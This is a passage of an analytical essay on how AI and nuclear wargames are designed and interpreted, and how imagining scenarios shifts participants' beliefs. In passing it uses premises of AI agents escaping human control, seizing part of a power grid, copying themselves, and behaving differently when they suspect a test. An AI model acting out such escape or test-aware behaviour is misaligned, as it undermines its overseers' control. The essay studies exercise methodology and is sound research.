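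| | Exploit only | Both | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half that rate | Had none | Had none |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | Had none | Had none |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with the exploit used them in the second. If the four groups were about the same size, roughly six exploit-only teams and three teams with both used nuclear weapons. Nine is a small number, but if the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine teams would have had it is about 1 in 500. The gap between six and three could easily be luck, and so could the gap in nuclear alerts.

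The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about destroying or disabling Other State's nuclear weapons before it could launch them. Twenty relied on the cyber attack alone, 19 combined it with other operations such as air strikes, and four, none of which had the exploit, left it out.

In the first scenario, about 60% of players in the vulnerability-only teams said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, a different effect from the one many theorists feared. Some said they doubted whether their own weapons would work. But several teams tried to get round the problem by automating a nuclear launch or letting lower-level commanders order one. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Other State had only attacked the control network. Such measures could make an accidental nuclear war more likely even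 if the team avoided striking first.

### How far the players trusted it

Schneider and colleagues attribute the bolder plans to overconfidence. They note that players relied on an uncertain exploit but played down a vulnerability with nearly the same description. Many teams with the vulnerability planned to fix it, although the organisers had told them they couldn't. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway, and many made it central.

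A team told that its weapon has a high probability of success isn't overconfident merely because it expects the weapon to work. The two handouts could also explain some of the contrast, because they presented the exploit's chance of success as fact but based the vulnerability on an intelligence report about what Other State believed it could do. A careful player might reasonably trust the fact more than the report.

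The teams that invented an exploit are better evidence. They had read that they had no access to Other State's network, so they were overriding a stipulated fact. The teams that planned to fix the vulnerability did the same. In both cases, the organisers had ruled out an option that the players wanted. Participants in an AI exercise might likewise recommend switching the AI off after reading that nobody can. However, the handout may have given teams the idea of an exploit, because teams that read they could not break into the enemy's nuclear network also learned that such attacks exist.

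The players also faced no consequences for trusting the exploit. Because there was no adjudication, it never failed, and no team had to deal with an enemy that had noticed the attack and could still launch. Some teams held back anyway because they feared retaliation or unintended effects, or wanted to save the exploit for later. An organiser could test how robust the other teams' confidence was by adding a turn in which the exploit works only partly.

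Players might also have used the exploit because they thought the organisers wanted them to. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this kind of influence in studies with more than 12,000 participants. Telling randomly chosen participants what the researchers hoped to find didn't change the effects of the experiments. That is reassuring about online surveys, but players in a three-hour game discuss their choices with colleagues and may wonder why the organisers included a special weapon if nobody was supposed to use it.

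Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely affect behaviour in a crisis. If a very strong exploit had changed nothing, they could have concluded that weaker ones wouldn't matter. But the exploit did change decisions, so the result applies to a worst case and may not hold for a weapon that is harder to use. AI exercises that assume an extremely capable system have the same limitation.

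An assumption about a weapon can also include an assumption about its target. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that such an exploit would be unlikely unless Other State had a highly centralised control network with few backups. Schneider (2026) has since argued that a network's structure determines whether a cyber attack on it is feasible and effective, and that highly centralised command hubs can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation. The handout gave the players only the result, so they had no reason to think about any of this. Likewise, the premise that an AI can shut down every power station includes an assumption about the power stations.

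### The accuracy of an AI weapon

In Schneider and colleagues' game, only some teams had the exploit. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave every team an AI-enabled weapon and varied how good it was. Their 214 players, who had experience in the military, government, intelligence or academia, formed 48 teams advising the US president.

The crisis takes place in 2026 near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese militia boats confront a US aircraft carrier group. The president wants to protect American lives first, then the ships, and to avoid escalation if possible. In the first move, teams recommended when American forces could fire and whether they could use the AI weapon, either fully automatically or only to select targets. The organisers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate. They also varied how well the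 crew had trained with it.

Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the experts recommended. In the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Teams then faced either a China that wanted to escalate or one that wanted to preserve the status quo, and this difference did affect their recommendations.

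The experts may have thought that even an accurate AI weapon was too risky in such a tense situation, or that it should be allowed to select targets but not fire on its own, however good it was. They may also have paid little attention to the accuracy figure. But with 48 teams, the study could only have detected large effects. If 12 of the 24 teams with the less accurate weapon had recommended using it, compared with 18 of the 24 with the more accurate one, a standard test would still not have ruled out chance.

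Teams also differed in how aggressive they were at the start. Of those that chose aggressive actions in the first move, 94% did so again in the second, compared with 65% of those that had chosen de-escalatory ones. These differences make the effect of a premise harder to see.

These results are consistent with RAND's Robot Insurgency, where participants' advice depended heavily on whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI had carried out the attack. Who has a technology, and what they intend to do with it, may matter more to advisers than how well it performs. But these results come from one game about one weapon, and a small improvement in accuracy isn't comparable to the difference between today's AI and AGI.

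### What one stated fact implies

Players told that a country has AGI might also assume that the country is rich, secretive or hostile, and base their advice on those assumptions. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) calls two versions of a scenario information equivalent if readers have the same beliefs about the background whichever version they read.

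They tested this in a survey of 3,080 Americans. Everyone read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy, others that it was not, and the researchers asked whether respondents would support attacking it. They also asked about ten things that the simplest version didn't mention, including the country's location, religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States.

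In that version, the two groups gave different answers about all ten. People who had read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a country that was richer, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. If they were less willing to attack it, that might have been because of the alliance rather than because it was a democracy.

Dafoe and colleagues explain this as sensible reasoning. Democracies are more likely than other countries to be rich and to be allied with the United States, so someone who learns that a country is a democracy should think both more likely. Players can't reason about AGI in quite this way because no country has it. They will probably think of the countries that lead in AI today, and some may think of films.

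A simple calculation shows how these inferences could distort a result. Suppose that players who consider a country hostile are 20 percentage points more likely to recommend a blockade. When they read that it has AGI, the share who consider it hostile rises from 30% to 60%, and support for a blockade rises by 10 points in total. If the two beliefs act separately:

Total change = effect of AGI itself + (rise in belief that the country is hostile × effect of that belief)

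10 points = 4 points + (0.3 × 20 points)

More than half of the change is due to a belief about hostility that the briefing never mentioned. An organiser would be wrong to report that AGI alone increased support for a blockade by 10 points, even though the random assignment was perfect.

If AGI would make a country rich, the players' response to its wealth is part of their response to AGI. An inference distorts the exercise when it concerns something AGI didn't cause, such as how rich or hostile the country was before it had the system. Dafoe and colleagues therefore asked what their imaginary country had been like ten years earlier. An organiser could similarly ask, "How hostile was this country before it built AGI?" and compare the answers of groups with different briefings.

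The date in a premise can have the same effect, because players told that AGI is ten years away may picture a different government and better defences than players told that it arrives next year.

### More detail or a chance event

Dafoe and colleagues tried telling people to think about the situation in general and not about any specific country, but it did not help. Schneider and colleagues had invented Our State and Other State partly to keep players from thinking of real countries, but 59% still did. The players named many different countries, including Pakistan, Germany and Venezuela, so no single country was likely to have biased the results.

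Another remedy is to describe the background. When Dafoe and colleagues specified the country's alliances, trade and military strength, the groups' beliefs about the alliances and trade became more similar, though not identical. Their beliefs about unspecified details, such as religion and oil, still differed widely. If organisers tell players that China has AGI and how large its economy is, players may therefore still make different guesses about China's intentions. A briefing that covered everything would be very long, and tired players would probably skim it.

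Extra details can also affect decisions in ways the organisers did not intend. In Schneider and colleagues' game, the booklets mentioned that the disputed region had a port, but the opening briefing did not. Many teams still discussed how important the port was to their goals. Americans did so especially often, because they found it hard to understand why a country would go to war over a semi-autonomous region with no strategic value, and the port gave them a reason.

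The most effective remedy was to make the difference between the stories a matter of chance. Everyone read about an army officer who shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, while in the other the president survives and the country stays democratic. Because the country is the same until the shooting, readers have little reason to imagine that its religion or trading partners differ between the versions. The groups' background beliefs were much more similar than with the other methods.

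An AI exercise could use the same idea by telling two groups of players that a Chinese laboratory has finished training an AGI. The first group is told that the system works, and the second that a fire destroyed the only copy that night. China's wealth, methods and intentions are the same in both briefings, so differences in the groups' advice should mostly come from whether China has the system. But the second group knows that China can build another one, so the comparison wouldn't show what players would advise if AGI were still decades away.

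Even a chance event can lead people to different conclusions about the setting. In another survey, Dafoe and colleagues described a company that gave out free childcare places by lottery. Respondents who read that they had won a place still pictured a somewhat different company from those who read that they had lost. The researchers suggest the losers may have assumed there were only a few places. Similarly, a reader might take the fire as a sign that the laboratory was badly run.

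Better wording doesn't necessarily change the conclusion. People were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the democracy survey, and the effect was slightly larger in the version with the assassination attempt. But without comparing the versions, the researchers couldn't have known how much of the effect came from what people had imagined.

### Recurring events in Intelligence Rising

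Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for events that recurred over the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, but they didn't assign different premises to different groups of players. Three facilitators separately listed the strategies and storylines they had noticed, then together sorted them into 12 clusters. The games gave players far more choices than a survey would, but the rules also influenced what happened.

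For example, companies in the game usually developed AI faster than governments could regulate it. Some government teams were still working on misinformation while companies were pursuing radically transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Government players could have acted early but usually didn't, which is some evidence of how those players make decisions. But the game can't show that companies would pull ahead by default, because that was one of its premises.

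| Recurring event | What the rules or facilitator contributed | What the players chose |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | Companies pull ahead unless governments act early | Governments mostly reacted to existing harms |
| China takes over its AI companies more easily | US attempts may have to pass checks for political or legal opposition | Chinese government and company teams worked together without instructions to do so |
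| Countries break AI agreements | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply | Usually at least one party defected |
| US policy changes after elections | An election every second turn, with dice to decide the winner | New presidents often abandoned earlier agreements |
| The world becomes less stable | A stability score falls as harms from AI go unaddressed | Teams let harms build up or attacked each other |
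| Teams use advanced AI before it is proven safe | Victory conditions reward success, and dice decide whether the AI is safe | No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns |

The last row is probably the most informative about the players. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team with radically transformative AI the option to wait. Many of these players knew about the dangers, and some had spent the game warning others about them, but none delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. However, the system often arrived on the final turn, when a team that waited might have had no later chance to win. The players also didn't face the consequences that a real company would. Organisers could test how much this mattered by adding two turns after deployment, or by not announcing which turn will be the last.

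Broken agreements are harder to interpret. In the few games that produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in private whether it intended to comply. This is a reasonable way to represent secret cheating, but it also reminds every player that cheating is possible. The question might therefore prompt a player to defect who would never have thought of it otherwise.

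Players' choices also depended on how they imagined the people they represented. They usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but most players were from Europe or the United States, so this is mainly evidence about Western views of China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents from different parties.

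The three facilitators in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study designed the game, ran it and wrote about it, and they acknowledge pushing the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They are of similar age and academic background, and they shared lessons between games, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports for about a quarter. Their account of what happened in "most games" therefore relies partly on memory, which is likely to favour dramatic outcomes such as nuclear war.

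The players weren't representative of decision-makers either. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, mostly through circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK and seven in the United States. It's unclear how the players' prior interest affected the results. People who worry about AI might be more cautious than real executives, in which case their failure to delay deployment would be especially striking. Or they might have read many stories about reckless AI races and acted one out.

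A pattern that follows from the rules can still be useful to someone with good independent reasons to accept those rules. If companies do develop AI faster than governments can respond, the game helps players see what might happen next.

Changing a rule would show how much it affects play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could already make this comparison, because they introduced a "policy tree" in 2023 and excluded the games that used it from their analysis. If government teams acted earlier in those games, some of their slowness in the others may have come from not knowing which policies were available. Randomly assigning games to use the policy tree or not would be a better test, because the players and real AI systems also changed over that period.

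### Language models as players

Varying a premise hundreds of times would be much cheaper if language models could replace human players. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. For each set-up, they ran 80 games in which one model simulated a team of six.

The models reproduced the experts' main responses fairly well. China's behaviour affected the choices of all three models, crew training affected only GPT-3.5's, and the AI weapon's accuracy had no effect on any of them. The match was weaker for individual actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The newer models were better at simulating a discussion, but their choices were no closer to the experts'.

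The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that the players had to discuss their differences. Describing the whole team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. Such a model would be a poor substitute for human players in an experiment about doubt, because a team of AGI sceptics might behave like a team of believers.

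Human players always know that the crisis isn't real. Lamparth and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the people they were simulating were only role-playing as military leaders, and the main results stayed the same. This result doesn't show how a current model would behave if it suspected it was in a test. For now, organisers could use models to find confusing sentences in a briefing before people play, but they would still need people to measure how a premise affects human advice.

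### The missing experiment

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that governments, funders and think tanks should invest in experimental wargames to find out how AI influences people making difficult decisions. For exercises with fixed AI premises, the most useful experiment would keep the crisis and the roles the same and randomly vary the date and the AI's capability.

For example, every team could advise the president after an AI system takes control of part of the US power grid. Half the teams would read that this happens next year, and half that it happens in ten years. Within each half, some would read that the AI can run only in the data centre where it started, and others that it can copy itself to ordinary computers.

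| | Needs its original data centre | Can copy itself to ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | Version A | Version B |
| In ten years | Version C | Version D |

Comparing A and C with B and D would show the effect of the capability, and comparing A and B with C and D would show the effect of the date, so every team would contribute to both comparisons. Teams would choose from the same list of actions, such as disconnecting data centres, contacting Beijing, taking over the company or putting the armed forces on alert.

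If the AI can't leave its data centre, disconnecting the building should stop it, so teams given that version ought to favour doing so. If they didn't, the organisers would suspect that the teams had misunderstood or ignored the briefing. The other choices would be more interesting, because it isn't obvious whether an AI that can copy itself would make officials more willing to work with Beijing.

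The date is harder to vary. If the ten-year briefing leaves the rest of the world unchanged, players will invent their own changes. If the organisers describe a changed world, they won't know whether the players are responding to the date or to the changes. They could give some of the ten-year teams an updated world and others only the new date. After the teams had chosen, all players would answer questions about their assumptions, including who was president and how well protected the grid was before the attack.

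Whether the experiment is practical depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. Suppose half the teams would contact Beijing with the less capable AI, and 80% would do so with the more capable one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, organisers would need about 36 teams with each type of AI, or 72 in total. If the share rose only from 50% to 65%, they would need about 334 teams in total, or 1,670 people in teams of five.

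The smaller experiment is realistic. Schneider and colleagues ran 115 teams, and RAND held 52 sessions in about a year. If RAND divided a typical session of 13 people into two teams, it could run 72 teams in 36 sessions. The organisers could also give every team the same first turn, before the AI appears, and record how aggressive each team is. Aggressive teams tend to stay aggressive, so adjusting for this initial difference would make the effect of the premise easier to detect.

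If the date made no difference to the advice, organisers could choose a near or distant one without worrying much about its effect, provided they had run enough teams to detect a difference that mattered. If the capability made a large difference, anyone reporting recommendations from an AI exercise would need to specify exactly what the AI could do.

The AI Futures Project may already have some relevant data, because its exercise uses dice to decide the AI's values. If it kept records of its 30 or more sessions, it could compare the decisions of players who faced an aligned AI with those of players who faced a misaligned one. With perhaps 15 sessions of each kind, only a very large difference would stand out. But the AI's values were already assigned at random, so the comparison would take little more work than reading the notes.

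## How the exercise changes what participants believe afterwards

An official who spends a two-hour exercise assuming that AGI exists may leave thinking it more likely to be built than she did before. The briefing gave her no evidence that anyone will build it, since the organisers told her they had invented the system. But psychologists have found since the 1970s that people tend to consider an event more probable after imagining it or explaining how it might happen.

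An exercise can change a participant's mind for good reasons, so it matters which of her beliefs has changed. Suppose the premise is that AI agents escape human control. Before the exercise, she thinks there is a 10% chance of this happening in the next five years, and a 20% chance that it would cause a national emergency if it did. The chance of such an emergency is then 2%. During the exercise, her group realises that all its plans rely on a telephone network that the agents could disable. If she raises her second estimate to 50%, the overall chance rises to 5%, although she still puts the chance of the premise at 10%. The change is reasonable because real emergency plans do depend on telephones.

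She would also reach 5% by raising the first estimate from 10% to 25% and keeping the second the same, but nothing in the exercise would justify that. If a questionnaire asked only how much she worried about an AI emergency, her answer would be the same in both cases.

### Imagining and explaining

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but their predictions of its season record showed no such effect.

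Some of the students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Carroll attributed the results to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event likely if it comes easily to mind. An exercise gives participants many details to recall. After two hours of Robot Insurgency, for example, they can picture the deaths in Los Angeles, the meeting that followed and the factories the agents seized.

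Knowing that an event is hypothetical doesn't prevent the effect. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) describe a 1977 experiment by Ross, Lepper and others in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories and then explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They considered the event more likely afterwards, although they knew it was hypothetical. Hirt and Markman also cite an experiment in which people who had explained a theory about social behaviour remained more confident in it a week later.

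Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) had people imagine events in their own lives, which is closer to what role-players do. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. People who had imagined the benefits of cable television were also more likely to ask for a free week's trial, and eventually to subscribe, than people who had received an information packet. The cable result is less relevant to a premise about AGI, because someone who pictures an evening with cable television may discover that they would enjoy it without changing any estimate of what will happen.

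### Why acceptance may affect belief

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and proposed a common cause. To explain or imagine a hypothesis, people temporarily assume that it is true and consider how well it accounts for the evidence. Doing so changes how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they judge the evidence. As a result, they become more confident in the hypothesis and give too little attention to other possibilities. According to Koehler, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as if it were true is enough to produce this effect.

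Facilitators who tell participants to accept a premise are asking them to reason as if it were true. Cohen's distinction between acceptance and belief still holds, since an official can reason from a premise about AGI without believing it. But if Koehler is right, doing so for two hours will tend to make her believe it a little more.

An experiment by Hirt and Markman shows how large the effect can be. They gave 307 students the files of a successful and an unsuccessful fire fighter and asked whether taking risks was related to success in the job. The files were balanced, with equal numbers of risky and cautious answers from each man. On a scale from −1 to 1, students who explained nothing estimated the correlation at 0.32 on average, perhaps because people expect fire fighters to be bold. The average was 0.65 among students who first explained why risk-takers might make better fire fighters,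 and −0.17 among those who explained why cautious people might.

Tabletop exercises differ from these experiments in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger. Hirt and Markman's students had to find reasons for a hypothesis, while RAND's participants spend most of their time deciding what to do about AI agents that already exist in the story. If finding reasons is what changes people's minds, players of Intelligence Rising or the AI Futures Project's exercise should be more affected than RAND's participants, because they watch the system develop step by step. Carroll's results suggest that just imagining an event may be enough. An exercise also lasts much longer than a written task, and the other people in the room behave as if the premise were true.

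The exercise could also make participants think an outcome is less likely. People seem to judge likelihood partly by how easily they can construct a story that leads to the outcome, so trying and failing to construct one may make them doubt it. An engineer who spends two hours failing to see how an AI agent could fit inside a water pump might leave more sceptical than she arrived.

Hirt and Markman found that explaining an outcome had less influence on participants who knew more about the sport in question. AI researchers may therefore be less affected by an exercise than diplomats, although even they know less about AGI than sports fans know about their sport.

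### The appeal of a detailed story

Adding a detail to a prediction can lower its probability but never raise it. People's judgements don't always follow this rule. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations.

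The average estimate was 0.14% for a suspension of relations and 0.47% for an invasion with a suspension. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. But the invasion gave the forecasters a reason why relations might be suspended.

The same forecasters put the probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of such a drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this difference was smaller because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices. A story should therefore raise an event's apparent likelihood most when it supplies a cause that people would not have thought of themselves. Most officials have never considered how an AI could escape human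 control, so a briefing that explains how may affect them more than a briefing about an oil shock.

The two estimates came from different groups, so the experiment shows that they are inconsistent but not which one is wrong. The forecasters who considered only a suspension may have underestimated its probability because they couldn't see what would cause it. An exercise could similarly correct an official who dismissed AGI only because she had never heard a coherent account of how it might arrive. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

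One of their reasons is that stories favour outcomes that result from a series of likely steps over outcomes that could come about in many ways, each of them unlikely. The arrival of AGI in 2027 makes a good story, whereas a delay could result from a shortage of chips, a financial crisis, a war, a new law or an unforeseen technical problem. Ten independent obstacles, each with a 7% chance of delaying AGI beyond 2027, would together have about a 52% chance of doing so, but a briefing that described any one of them would still seem far-fetched.

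### Considering another outcome

For their third study, early in the 1993 baseball season, Hirt and Markman recruited 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the sport. Everyone read scouting reports on the seven teams competing for first place in one division. Some then imagined that the Montreal Expos had won and wrote down the evidence that might have allowed them to predict the win. Others did the same and then explained a victory by another team. Finally, everyone estimated the probability that the Expos would win.

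| Outcomes that participants explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos win | 69% |
| Expos win, then St. Louis Cardinals win | 45% |
| Expos win, then Chicago Cubs win | 51% |
| Expos win, then a team of the participant's choice wins | 45% |
| Expos win, then Florida Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining a Cardinals or Cubs victory removed all or most of the effect, but explaining a Marlins victory didn't, because the Marlins were a new team and hardly anyone thought they could win. Trying to make a case for them presumably left people as confident in the Expos as before.

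Hirt and Markman think that a plausible alternative makes people realise the result is less predictable than it seemed, so they start considering other possibilities too. Another of their studies, with 548 students, supports this. Some students explained a narrow win and a convincing win by the same football team, in either order. Their predictions became as balanced as those of students who had explained a win for each side, even though the facts they remembered still favoured the team they had written about more than the facts remembered by students who had explained nothing.

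This could mean that playing through two different AGI crises would be enough to weaken participants' belief in either one. Relying on that would be risky, because the students already knew that either team could win, whereas an official who has played through two AGI crises may never ask whether AGI will arrive at all.

### Evidence from AI exercises

The substantial changes of belief that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report from Intelligence Rising are mainly their own. The three facilitators say they now worry much more about the consequences of an AI race, particularly a direct military conflict caused by fears about AI. They are also more willing to accept that China might "win" the race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They write that the game gave them a visceral experience of rapid progress, which they sometimes find hard to reconcile with daily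 life. They also say they swing between optimism and pessimism about the outcome.

Most of these beliefs concern what would happen during a race, so the facilitators may have legitimately learned from watching many groups try to cooperate. But the facilitators had written the rules of those races. They were also far more exposed to the game than any player. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the three facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 of the games, and psychologists have found that imagining an event can affect belief more when it is done repeatedly. An exercise may therefore change its facilitators' beliefs more than those of people who attend once.

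Some of the facilitators' new beliefs would probably have formed without the game, because AI improved enormously over the four years of games and ChatGPT came out in the middle of them. The facilitators say they were unprepared for their own instinctive reactions when such progress suddenly appeared in a product.

The facilitators believe the game has shown players how complex and uncertain the governance of AI is. This is an impression, but their paper also mentions forthcoming evaluations of the players by Lara Mani and others. Players' own answers would be better evidence than facilitators' memories, although the evaluations would not be fully independent because Mani also contributed to the game's design.

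Adler played the AI in a simulation, and he says in the title of his account that it changed how he thinks about AI risk. He is only one participant, and people whose opinions didn't change have less reason to write about the exercise. He already thought that nobody knew how to make AI systems behave as people want. The benefit he mentions is a new perspective on what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. He may have gained this understanding without raising his estimate of how soon such an AI will exist.

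Players' previous opinions make impressions even harder to interpret. If a player of Intelligence Rising arrives thinking that AGI is 90% likely within ten years, the game can hardly raise that estimate. A facilitator who hears her speak with conviction about AGI at the end may credit the game with a belief she already held.

Organisers could measure the effect on participants' beliefs fairly easily. Before the first briefing, they could ask a randomly chosen half of the people in each session to estimate the probability of the premise, then ask the other half after the last turn. If the later estimates were higher on average, the exercise would be the likely cause. Asking everyone twice would show how each person's estimate had changed, but participants would remember their first answer, and might change it to please the organisers or repeat it to appear consistent.

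If estimates typically varied by about 25 percentage points from person to person, organisers would need about 100 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point increase. That would take 15 or 16 sessions of 13 people, far fewer than RAND runs in a year.

### Teaching or persuasion

The stated purposes of Intelligence Rising are to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of the catastrophic and existential risks of advanced AI. Its designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that players would consider that possibility. Whether this is education or persuasion depends on what players are meant to conclude and how they are meant to reach that conclusion.

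The exercise can be defended as education because many people have never thought seriously about rapid progress in AI, and a game lets them experience how events might move too fast for governments, which a lecture can only describe. Teachers often use situations that are worse than normal. A pilot in a flight simulator may deal with three engine failures in one afternoon, and people accept this as training, not alarmism. The designers of Intelligence Rising have also published their purposes and their reasons for the fast pace, and they tell players in the debrief that nobody can be sure events will move so quickly.

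But the pilot knows from accident records and her own flights that engines rarely fail. Players have no such record for AGI, so they may treat the pace of the game as information about the real pace. They also cannot challenge it during play, because it is part of the rules. A lecturer who claimed that AI would transform the world in eight years would have to give reasons that the audience could dispute. If Koehler is right, players may become more confident in the claim just by reasoning as if it were true.

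Participants who accept one part of a detailed story may also come to believe other parts of it. The essay *Burdensome Details* warns that people may accept "huge packages of unsupported claims" along with a few strong-sounding assertions. A participant in the AI Futures Project's exercise might have good reasons to believe that AI will soon write most software. She could leave also believing that China will steal the best model and that governments will hardly intervene before then, because these were part of the same story.

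The most serious objection is that the method could persuade participants of the opposite conclusion equally well. An organiser could run a session based on CFG's "Plateau" scenario, in which AI companies run out of good data and investors lose interest. Officials who spent two hours planning for the AI industry's collapse might well leave thinking it more likely. People who worry about AGI would be right to complain that the session had given those officials no evidence, but an exercise that assumes fast progress gives participants no evidence either.

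Organisers can still reasonably use an exercise to persuade someone that a rapid transition is possible, or that her department has no plan for one, because she can check both conclusions afterwards. If they also want participants to believe that AGI is likely by a certain date, they should argue for that date separately and allow people to disagree.

A few games of Intelligence Rising were for AI companies, whose staff have more influence over AI than most participants. The designers hope that players will become more careful, but this is also an assumption, because staff might respond to a story about a race by slowing down or by trying harder to win. An organiser who asks only whether players now take AI more seriously would count either response as a success.

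### What a debrief can correct

The simplest remedy is to tell participants that the scenario is not a prediction. Organisers should do this, but it probably won't remove the effect. Hirt and Markman told the baseball fans that nobody yet knew which team would win, but those who explained an Expos victory still put its probability 23 points higher than the control group did.

It would be more useful for organisers to say how likely they think the premise is. Given a statement like "We think there is a 15% chance of such a system by this date", participants can compare the number with their own and ask what it is based on. The number will influence participants too, so organisers who want to measure the effect of the exercise should collect everyone's estimates before revealing it.

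Contrasting scenarios have better experimental support. An organiser with only two hours doesn't have to run a second exercise, because the baseball fans only wrote an explanation. In the last ten minutes, each participant could imagine that the scenario's date has passed without any such AI, and write down what happened instead. Participants should choose the explanation themselves, since the baseball study suggests that this works at least as well as assigning an alternative. People who expect fast progress might find a sudden end to AI research as implausible as the fans found a Marlins victory, but they might accept that a war had cut off the supply of chips.

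This remedy would at best return participants to roughly what they would have believed without the exercise. It would also undo a useful correction if an official's original estimate was far too low. Organisers could therefore also hand out evidence about actual AI progress for participants to read after they have written their alternative.

A debrief can also ask for probabilities, which would at least make inconsistent beliefs visible. Participants could estimate separately:

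- the chance that AI agents will escape human control within five years
- the chance that they will do so and also attack the power supply
- the chance that the government could restore power within a week of such an attack

Some participants will probably make the second estimate higher than the first, which is a logical error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students two questions, on the same page, about the men in a health survey: what percentage had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second question.

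Explaining the rule doesn't always help either. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 students about bets on two sequences of dice rolls, the longer of which contained the shorter. Shown an argument for each bet, 76% recognised that the shorter sequence had to be more probable. A similar argument was much less effective when the problem was about Linda, whose description made people think she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. An AI scenario is more like Linda's description than a dice game, so facilitators should go through participants' numbers with them instead of just stating the rule.

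Participants should write down their estimates privately before the discussion starts, and organisers could ask the same questions again a month later. By then participants may have forgotten the facilitator's warnings but still remember the scenario's burning factories, so their answers would be closer to the beliefs they will use at work.

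## What the results support if the premise may be false

Even if every group that plays an exercise about rogue AI recommends the same policy, whether an official should fund it depends partly on how likely rogue AI is. She has to get that probability from another source, because the organisers told the participants to take rogue AI for granted.

### How the probability changes the choice

If p is the probability that the premise is true, the expected value of a policy is:

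V = p × V(if true) + (1 − p) × V(if false)

Participants spend the session working out what a policy would achieve in the crisis, which helps to estimate V(if true). The session gives them no evidence about p. It gives them very little about V(if false) because they seldom discuss what downsides the policy would have if the crisis never came.

For example, policy A might put a shutdown switch in every robot, drone and power station, while policy B might train a small team to respond to large cyberattacks. Measured as benefits minus costs, A might be worth +10 if rogue AI agents attack and −4 if they don't, and B might be worth +3 if they attack and +1 if they don't. If p is the probability of an attack, A's expected value is 14p − 4 and B's is 2p + 1, so A is better only if p is greater than 5/12, or about 42%.

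| Probability of the premise | Value of A | Value of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.6 | 1.2 | B |
| 30% | 0.2 | 1.6 | B |
| 42% | About 1.8 | About 1.8 | Neither |
| 70% | 5.8 | 2.4 | A |
| 100% | 10 | 3 | A |

Participants who reason from the premise are comparing the options in the bottom row, where A is clearly better. An official who thinks there is a 10% chance of such an attack should choose B, even if she agrees with everything the participants said about the crisis.

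The exercise can still help the official by changing the threshold, even if she learns nothing about the probability of an attack. A is worth 7 more than B if the premise is true and 5 less if it is false, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 7), or about 42%. Suppose engineers in the session point out that the agents could disable many of the switches, which reduces A's value in an attack from 10 to 6. A's advantage falls to 3, and the threshold rises to 5 ÷ (5 + 3), or about 63%.

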